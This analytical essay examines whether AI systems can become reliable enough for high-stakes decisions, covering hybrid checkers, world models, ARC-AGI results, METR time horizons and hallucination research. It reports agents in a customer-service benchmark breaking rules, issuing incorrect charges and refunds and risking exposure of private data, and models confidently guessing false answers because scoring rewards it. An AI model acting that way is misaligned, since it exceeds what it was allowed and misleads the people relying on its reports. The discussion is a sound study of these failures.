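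Engineers can add such a checker without inventing a new kind of neural network. DeepMind, for example, built AlphaProof around a language model it had already trained. The evidence therefore supports combining existing components in new ways, for tasks where people can define a correct answer precisely, more than it supports replacing neural networks. For intelligence reports, a checker could require every claim about cargo to quote a line of the manifest, and reject any quotation that does not appear there. This would catch invented entries, but a report would still pass if the chatbot quoted a real entry for industrial pumps and wrongly concluded that they were meant for enriching uranium.

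## The case for systems that learn a model of how the world works

Supporters of hybrids want to add explicit rules to neural networks. Other researchers think the problem is what the networks learn, because a network that relies on a coincidence, such as the bright water around the tankers, will fail when the coincidence no longer holds. These researchers want AI systems to learn a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions.

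### A classifier that relies on snow

Suppose an army trains a network to tell tracked vehicles from wheeled ones in aerial photographs. The training pictures are split evenly between the two types. Snow lies on the ground in 90% of the pictures of tracked vehicles and 10% of the pictures of wheeled ones. The tracks are hard to see from the air, so judging by the vehicle's shape is right only 85% of the time. Snow is the better clue, so the network makes the fewest training errors by following the snow whenever the two clues disagree, which makes it right 90% of the time. In summer there is no snow, so it labels every vehicle as wheeled, and its accuracy falls to 50% if the two types are still equally common.

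A causal model represents what would happen if something changed, as well as which things tend to occur together. Suppose snow and tracked vehicles appeared together only because the photographers happened to visit the tracked vehicles' base in winter. A system whose causal model included this fact could stop using snow as a cue once it learned that the season had changed. It would rely on shape instead and be right 85% of the time.

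The pictures alone don't show which causal model is correct. Suppose instead that commanders send tracked vehicles wherever snow falls, because wheels get stuck. The training pictures could be the same, but tracked vehicles really would be rare in summer, at about one in ten, so a network that labelled everything in summer as wheeled would be right about 90% of the time. The best way to label summer pictures depends on why snow and tracks went together, which more pictures of the same kind would not show.

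### LeCun's proposal

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made the best-known proposal for a system built around a world model. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a design with six modules, and slides by LeCun (2022) explain what each one does. If a robot arm has to clear a table, for example, a perception module uses the camera image to estimate the table's current state. The world model predicts the states that a possible sequence of actions would produce. A cost module scores each predicted state, with higher scores for worse states, and an actor module searches for the sequence with the lowest total score. A short-term memory stores past states and their scores, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task. After each action, the robot can take a new image and plan again.

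The world model predicts abstract states rather than pixels or words. To predict the next frame of a video filmed from a moving car, a network would have to predict the movement of every roadside leaf, which is impossible and mostly useless. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each part of a video into a list of numbers. Another network estimates the list for a hidden part from the lists for the visible parts. Because training compares these lists rather than images, the encoder can drop unpredictable details, such as the movement of the leaves, and keep details that affect what happens next, such as the position of the car in front.

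The cost module also contains the safety constraints. Some parts of the cost describe the task, and others are fixed guardrails that training can't alter, such as a very high cost for swinging the arm towards a person. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, presents such systems as "steerable and safe". The guardrails have an advantage over a penalty in a network's training loss because the system applies them to every plan before it acts.

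A system that plans with a world model applies its guardrails to predicted states, not real ones. If the model wrongly predicts that a person will step back, a plan can satisfy the guardrail and still injure the person. The risk grows as the system compares more plans. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans, and for each one the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly predicting an excellent result. If these errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one plan looks excellent by mistake (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63), and the system will tend to choose that plan.

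The most substantial implementation so far is V-JEPA 2, from 2025. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It then scored 77.3% accuracy on a test of recognising movements and 39.7%, with five guesses allowed, on a test of predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next. After further training on fewer than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video, it could plan the movements of real robot arms without training on the specific task. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that this worked in new environments on tasks that involve grasping objects, but the robot received its subgoals in advance, so it did only part of the planning itself.

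That is very little robot data for a robot that works in unfamiliar rooms, which is some evidence that world models help under distribution shift. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because moving objects about a table doesn't test the guardrails, which matter most for dangerous machinery. The abstraction also carries a risk, since the planner can't account for details that the encoder has dropped.

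LeCun, who regards language models as a dead end for human-level intelligence, left Meta in early 2026 to lead a company that is developing this approach for robotics and industry. Other researchers use "world model" for quite different systems, including language models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict how a text-based environment will respond to an agent's actions. A separate agent can use it as a simulator, or a single model can learn both to predict and to act.

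### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that makes good decisions across a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure decision quality by regret, which is how far the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible. The agent's decisions determine the causal model exactly if regret is zero. If regret is small, the model's error is at most roughly proportional to the regret, although weak causal links may be impossible to recover.

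The proof shows how an observer could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. In the vehicle example, suppose the classifier is ideal and the weather is made random in a share q of cases, with a coin toss deciding whether there is snow. If only the photographers' schedule linked snow to tracks, snow becomes a worse clue as q rises. It points to the right answer with probability 0.9 − 0.4q, which falls below 0.85, the accuracy of shape, once q exceeds 1/8. The classifier should then switch from snow to shape. But if commanders send tracked vehicles wherever snow falls, changing the weather changes the vehicles too, and the classifier should never switch. Whether and when it switches therefore reveals something about both the causal structure and the probabilities. Richens and Everitt use many such mixtures to recover every causal relation that bears on the agent's score.

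The theorem's assumptions are demanding:

- The agent must do well under every local change to every variable in the environment, and under every random mixture of such changes. A local change alters a variable without reference to the others, as when somebody removes the snow or moves an object in an image.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever it must learn here, it must also learn when it has to detect the change for itself.
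- The variables include every common cause, each has a finite number of possible values, and the best decision depends on the environment.
- The agent's decision doesn't alter the part of the environment that determines its score. Labelling a photograph meets this condition, but boarding a ship does not, because it changes what happens next.

Even then, the theorem holds only for almost all environments, because in a few finely balanced cases a cause has no effect on the expected score. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that change the environment. They also acknowledge that some shifts, such as new variables appearing, don't fit their framework naturally, which is a serious omission for war.

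Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor can't learn by making random decisions and seeing who recovers. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must already have learned how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI system that adapted equally well would need the same knowledge.

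### Agents that pursue long goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change their environment. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can observe all of it and get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

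An observer can then offer the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues. Its choices reveal the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose an agent achieves goals of up to 51 steps at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would. If an action has a 50% chance of leading to a particular outcome, an estimate of that chance worked out from the agent's behavior will be off by at most about 11 percentage points. If the agent does as well on goals of up to 501 steps, the limit falls to about 3 points. An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore have learned a good model of how its environment works, even if nobody trained it to build one.

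The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the same agent with n = 51 could be wrong by almost 0.007, nearly seven times the true figure, so it might act as if the event never happens. Richens and colleagues say that any imperfect agent, or any agent limited to goals of finite length, may not need to learn some low-probability transitions. In a nuclear plant, those transitions could be the ones that lead to an accident. They also prove that an agent needs no world model if its goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action.

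*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe. This matters because military and medical decisions nearly always involve hidden facts.

### Why the theorems don't settle the dispute

These theorems show that a robust agent must have a world model, but not that training a system to build one will make it robust. Richens and Everitt also proved a converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model, including every common cause, can work out good decisions under such shifts. But training may not produce such a model, and they point out that no agent can learn one if the training data don't determine it, as with the photographs of vehicles. A system trained to predict how scenes change could still learn to associate snow with tracks.

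An agent can also fail despite having a good model. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then recovered a world model from each agent's choices. The recovered models were accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals. Yet the agents failed completely at some goals, however much training they had. Someone using an agent for high-stakes decisions would care about those goals, and the world model's average accuracy wouldn't identify them.

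Competence at many goals is poor evidence of how a system will behave under distribution shift, when its environment changes. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. If two things always change together, an agent can plan well without learning which causes the other, until somebody changes one of them separately.

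The theorems also apply to any agent that performs well enough, whatever its architecture. If a large language model is robust in the theorems' sense, it already contains a world model. Richens and Everitt discuss an experiment in which a language model, trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for board positions outside its training data.

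Richens and colleagues nevertheless see a reason to build explicit world models. If every general agent must learn one, a designer might as well train it directly, and people could then inspect it, plan with it or use it in safety proofs. This is a reasonable engineering argument that an explicit world model might be convenient, but it doesn't show that a network without one would be less robust.

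### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet tried to measure generalisation directly. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent. A system that gets enough practice can therefore be very skilled without being very intelligent.

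Chollet built the first ARC-AGI test on this definition. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, he hypothesised in 2019 that existing approaches couldn't easily beat it. He was right for several years. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20%, using a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reported that the best score had risen that year from 33% to 55.5%, and concluded that "new ideas are still needed".

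Language models that reason at length before answering later did much better on this test. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on it and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced grid puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). To score each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the AI used and squares the result, with a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The foundation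 says people can solve all of the games, but this only means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, so a typical person might not complete them all.

The scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to keep earlier work available. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's own test of an earlier model with similar memory settings.

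| Model | Score in 2026 with the standard setup | Score with the company's memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (by July) | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The figures for Sol may not be directly comparable, since 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the improvement as a tripling. For Astra, memory made more difference than reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when the like-for-like comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%.

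The Standard harness is better for comparing models. The other figure is more useful to somebody who plans to use Astra with its usual memory features, because a reliability claim has to cover the whole system. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer, but not software designed around the test. *ARC-AGI-3* shows why with one such harness, which raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

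### Can deep learning generalise after all?

These results are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that deep learning can't generalise beyond its training data. The test uses private games that its designers deliberately made unlike the public examples, yet the best score in the standard setup rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. Astra, at its highest reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation to record the positions of objects, the rules of each game and its plans. When it could also run code, it wrote programs to simulate some of the games, and in one case a program to check its predictions against what happened. It built symbolic world models during the test, without engineers designing a separate module for each game.

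It remains unclear how much training on similar puzzles helps the models. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 received an earlier ARC task as a grid of numbers and correctly named the colours they stand for, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor its colour code. The foundation believes that companies' models had learned from huge numbers of ARC-like tasks, whether or not the companies intended this. Something similar may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of puzzle games, showed a much smaller improvement over the previous model. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on that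 kind of puzzle, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

Chollet's position has also narrowed. *ARC-AGI-3* credits reasoning models with some ability to adapt to new tasks, but holds that they work best in domains that their training covers well and where a program can check the answers exactly. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) also ties reasoning performance to the model's knowledge of a domain. Both papers predate the summer's large gains, which weaken the case. But if the point about exact checking still holds, it matters a great deal for intelligence work, where analysts may never learn the right answer.

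The results so far give little reason to think that only a system built like LeCun's can learn how an unfamiliar environment works. Defenders of new architectures can still argue that scaling and more training have prepared models for more situations, but that the models still depend on having trained on similar ones. That is possible, but it is a much weaker claim than the original, and it can't be tested with puzzles that resemble the training data.

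A system can score high without meeting many of the requirements for reliability. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" and notes that its games have fixed goals and deterministic rules, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Nothing changes while the player is thinking, and some games include an undo button. The player loses only a few points for a mistaken action, whereas a mistaken boarding could start a war. The score also doesn't measure whether the system warns people when its model of the situation is wrong.

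Astra did less well on other tests. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, measured a hallucination rate of 51% on its knowledge benchmark, down from 92% for the previous model, and found that Astra had become worse at banking support and at reasoning over long documents. OpenAI's launch post gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% on its own benchmark. The two benchmarks measure different things, and two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI had published barely any details about its version, not even the number of questions.

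## The case that larger general-purpose models will become reliable without a new design

Researchers who call for symbolic rules or world models generally assume that today's kind of neural network will stay unreliable, while others expect ordinary progress to make it reliable. The latter argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes at each stage of a task and detects more of those it does make, because much of the knowledge needed to do a job is also needed to check it. The model can then correct its mistakes or request help. If they are right, models will become more reliable as they become more capable, and a hospital or an army that wants a dependable system will need a better model of the current kind.

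The best evidence for this view comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that the length of software task that leading models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attribute the increase mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A programming job that takes a person all day offers many chances to go wrong, so a model that couldn't recover from errors would rarely finish one.

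METR states on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it expects a similar trend at higher success rates, because the length of tasks that models complete 50% of the time has grown in much the same way as the length they complete 80% of the time. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 make the general argument harder to dismiss, since sceptics had expected such puzzles to need new ideas.

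### What a time horizon measures

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It pays specialists to do most of the tasks, has the model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. METR reads the 50% horizon off this curve, and finds the 80% horizon the same way.

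METR (2026) explains that a horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an AI can work independently. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users could work around the consistent failures if they knew in advance which tasks would cause them.

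Horizons rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives a horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. Horizons at an 80% success rate are much shorter, at about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

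The recent figures are very uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used, and Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and that METR measured human times for just 5 of those and estimated the rest. A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7 (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*).

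The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The stable doubling time supports those who expect steady progress, but anyone deciding whether to rely on a particular model also needs to know that model's horizon.

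### From half the time to almost every time

High-stakes decisions require a success rate far above 50%, so it matters what an agent's 50% horizon implies about higher success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute's worth of human work, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying each minute. Under this model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 25% chance of completing a 32-hour task, because it has to get through two 16-hour stretches, each with a 50% chance of success.

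In general, if the 50% horizon is h, the longest task the agent completes with probability p is

h × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

By this calculation, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5.2 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. It would meet the 99.9% standard only on tasks that take a person about 1.4 minutes or less.

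This calculation also lets believers in scaling estimate when models will become reliable. Ord worked out that, if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and the 99.9% horizon about six years after. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would shorten those delays to about two and three years. On these assumptions, the faster rate would cut the failure rate on any fixed task by a factor of ten in a little over a year, and models would eventually become reliable at that task.

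But the constant failure rate doesn't fit the measurements very well. It predicts an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours for Mythos Preview, compared with Naam's figure of about 4 hours. For Opus 4.6 it predicts 3.9 hours, but METR's curve gave a little over one hour.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that uses a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. The curve's extra parameter, k, equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is less than 1 if the rate appears to fall as tasks get longer. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones, so its 99% horizon is shorter.

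The choice of curve makes an enormous difference, as these calculations for a 16-hour horizon show:

| Assumption | 80% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| METR's type of curve, set to 4 hours at 80% | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 58 seconds |
| Weibull curve, set to 4 hours at 80% | 4 hours | 5 minutes | 19 seconds |
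| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 1 second |

At 99.9% reliability, the longest and shortest horizon estimates differ by a factor of almost 80. METR's type of curve fits its data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. He concludes that horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

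METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. In its March analysis, models occasionally failed tasks that should be very easy. When the analyst counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, while its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours because the fitted curve became steeper. One of the alternative curves in that analysis never rises above a 99.5% success rate, however short the task, and a model with such a ceiling would have no 99.9% horizon.

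Shortening a task may not make it much easier for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Several of the 99% estimates in the table fall inside that range. The 80% horizons are rough but based on data, whereas the figures for 99% and above depend mostly on the choice of curve and shouldn't guide deployment decisions.

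### Whether agents become steadier as they work

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that horizon curves can't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works on a task. Such a decline could produce a value of k below 1, but so could differences between tasks.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, and its failure rate is constant within each task. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 64 hours for easy tasks and 4 hours for hard ones. It will complete about 73% of 4-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, 73% at 4 hours would imply only 28% at 16 hours. The agent's failure rate therefore seems to drop over time, but only because most of the long tasks it completes are easy.

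Repeated attempts at the same task show how far success depends on the task itself. Zhao used them to test whether the failure rate stays level or falls during a task. In METR's older data, the results for five leading models counted against both possibilities, which suggests that the rate may rise. This conclusion depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, including that separate batches of attempts are independent. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also points out that a poor match between human time and difficulty could produce the same result. Nobody has established whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a long task, and the difference matters a great deal for uses such as monitoring a chemical plant overnight.

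### Software tests and real work

METR's tasks also differ from high-stakes decisions, such as whether to board a suspicious ship, in three ways that probably make the models look better than they are. A computer can score every task automatically, no task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, and very few tasks punish mistakes heavily. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes all three from METR's own list of differences from real work.

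METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that models' abilities are growing quickly but becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The report links the gap to reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding.

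The gap looks larger in data from AI companies. Naam calculates that on real work inside the companies, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. METR timed people who were new to each task, and an expert in the field might work up to ten times faster, which explains part of the gap. But Naam's extrapolations from METR's results give task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, so expertise can't explain the whole gap. At least some of the reliability that models show on tidy software tasks seems to disappear in messier work.

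Marcus goes further and says that a graph based on only a 50% success rate does not address reliability "at all". That seems too strong, because the 80% horizon has grown along with the 50% horizon, and a model can extend either only by failing less often on tasks of a given length. He also thinks much of the recent improvement comes from code interpreters, verification and other symbolic tools rather than from larger neural networks. If he is right, models are becoming more reliable partly because engineers are turning them into hybrids, at least in the broad sense.

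### Reliability in repeated tests

Time horizons mix reliability with capability. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately, in terms of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds.

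Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, to zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded the instructions for each task in five ways, injected faults into the software tools with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of data and tools. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used a language model to check the records for broken rules.

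Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Some components did much better than others:

- Calibration improved noticeably, so recent models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate.
- The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most of their violations were not severe. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common kind.
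- Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.
- Consistency stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and their costs varied widely from one attempt to the next.
- Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models had become worse.

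Models have become better at following rules, but this has not solved the problem. Rabanser and colleagues warn that even rare severe violations, such as exposing private data, can do enough harm to rule out using a model in high-stakes settings.

The discrimination result matters most for the argument that reliability follows capability, because that argument assumes that better models detect more of their own mistakes. Better calibration can't replace discrimination, since it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. The consistency result also counts against the argument, because smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to solve a problem. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, but their reliability improved less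 than their accuracy.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. The team used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and ran each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The language model that judged safety may have made mistakes. Running the models at a temperature of zero may have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

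Errors in the benchmark also affect the results. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the main results use only the remaining 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised measured predictability, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

If models became capable enough to always be right, they would also be perfectly consistent, and separate measures of reliability would be redundant. Rabanser and colleagues agree, but point out that current models are far from perfect accuracy. Until then, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and only one of them may be safe to use.

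A better reply from supporters of scaling is that a model may have to become less consistent before it becomes reliable. Under the study's formula, an agent gets a perfect consistency score on a task it always fails, as well as on one it always completes. A model that is gradually learning a task therefore goes through a period of inconsistency, and low scores may partly reflect tasks at the edge of what current models can do. If so, more progress of the same kind would raise the scores.

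This reply works for a fixed set of tasks, but people give harder tasks to better models. Researchers design harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, and an intelligence agency that found a chatbot reliable at listing cargo might next ask it what the cargo was for. Reliability could then improve on each task while the systems in use still made frequent mistakes.

### Why language models guess

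Language models often state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes such errors to how developers train and score models.

Part of the problem arises when a model first learns from text. Kalai and colleagues show that the objectives of this training would lead to errors even if every training text were true. For example, no rule connects a person's name to their birthday, so a model that has hardly ever seen a particular birthday can't work it out. But it has seen many thousands of other birthdays, so it can easily produce a plausible date.

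Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but common scoring methods discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing a fact correctly gets 0.1 points on average if it guesses and none if it abstains. Developers who train models to score well on these benchmarks therefore reinforce guessing.

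Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it needs to be before it answers, and penalising wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 9 points at t = 0.9. With that penalty, a model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure would gain half a point on average (0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5), so it should answer. The required confidence should be much higher for a report that could send an armed party onto a foreign ship than for a question about film trivia.

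Under this explanation, models guess because of how they are trained and scored rather than because of their architecture. The explanation doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and it also covers models that reason at length or search for information. If engineers trained a completely new kind of system on the same scores, those scores would still reward guessing. Developers could also change the scoring for their existing models. D'Avila Garcez may be right that AI needs systems that never make things up, but a neural network that abstains whenever it is unsure would largely achieve this without any symbolic component.

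The same explanation counts against relying on scale alone. A larger model has learned more facts and will guess wrongly less often, but the usual scoring still rewards guessing when it lacks the answer. Changing the scoring only helps if the model can identify which of its answers are doubtful, and that ability hadn't improved on GAIA. A model that abstains too readily may also give no help to an officer who has ten minutes to decide about a ship.

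### Random and systematic errors

The kind of error a model makes affects how easily people can correct it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Suppose the pressure in a boiler is 100 bar. A system that always reads it as 103 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A system that reads it as 97 half the time and 103 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have an average squared error of 9. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first system and 100% for the second.

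The main finding is that errors become less systematic as models reason for longer, even when the researchers control for task difficulty. The effect of size was less uniform, but larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings. A larger model's total error can still fall while random variation accounts for more of what remains. The results suggest that scale alone is unlikely to make a model's behaviour consistent.

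Engineers can reduce random errors without a new architecture by running a model several times and taking the majority answer. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three attempts is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting does not remove systematic errors, because every attempt tends to give the same wrong answer. In METR's data, according to an analysis that Zhao cites, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Many failures therefore repeat across attempts, and voting would not correct them.

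A vote also has to happen before anyone acts. An analyst can have a chatbot read a manifest three times and compare the results, but an agent that has opened the wrong valve in a chemical plant can't undo the damage by running the task again.

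## The case that human judgement cannot be replaced

Larger models, world models and symbolic rules could all make an AI system's answers correct more often, but some critics think this would not be enough for high-stakes decisions. A correct answer about a ship's cargo doesn't settle whether to board the ship, because somebody has to decide whether stopping the cargo is worth the risk of a fight. These critics call this kind of decision judgement and argue that it has to come from people.

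People who say human judgement cannot be replaced may mean any of three things. One claim is that no machine could ever exercise judgement, whatever its design. A weaker claim is that machines can't do so yet, which could become false within a year. The third is a moral claim that machines should not make certain decisions even if they could make them well, and better technology alone can't refute it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives a civilian example of a student who is proud of her creative essay and gets a perfect score, but is disappointed to learn that a computer graded it, even though she has no error to complain about.

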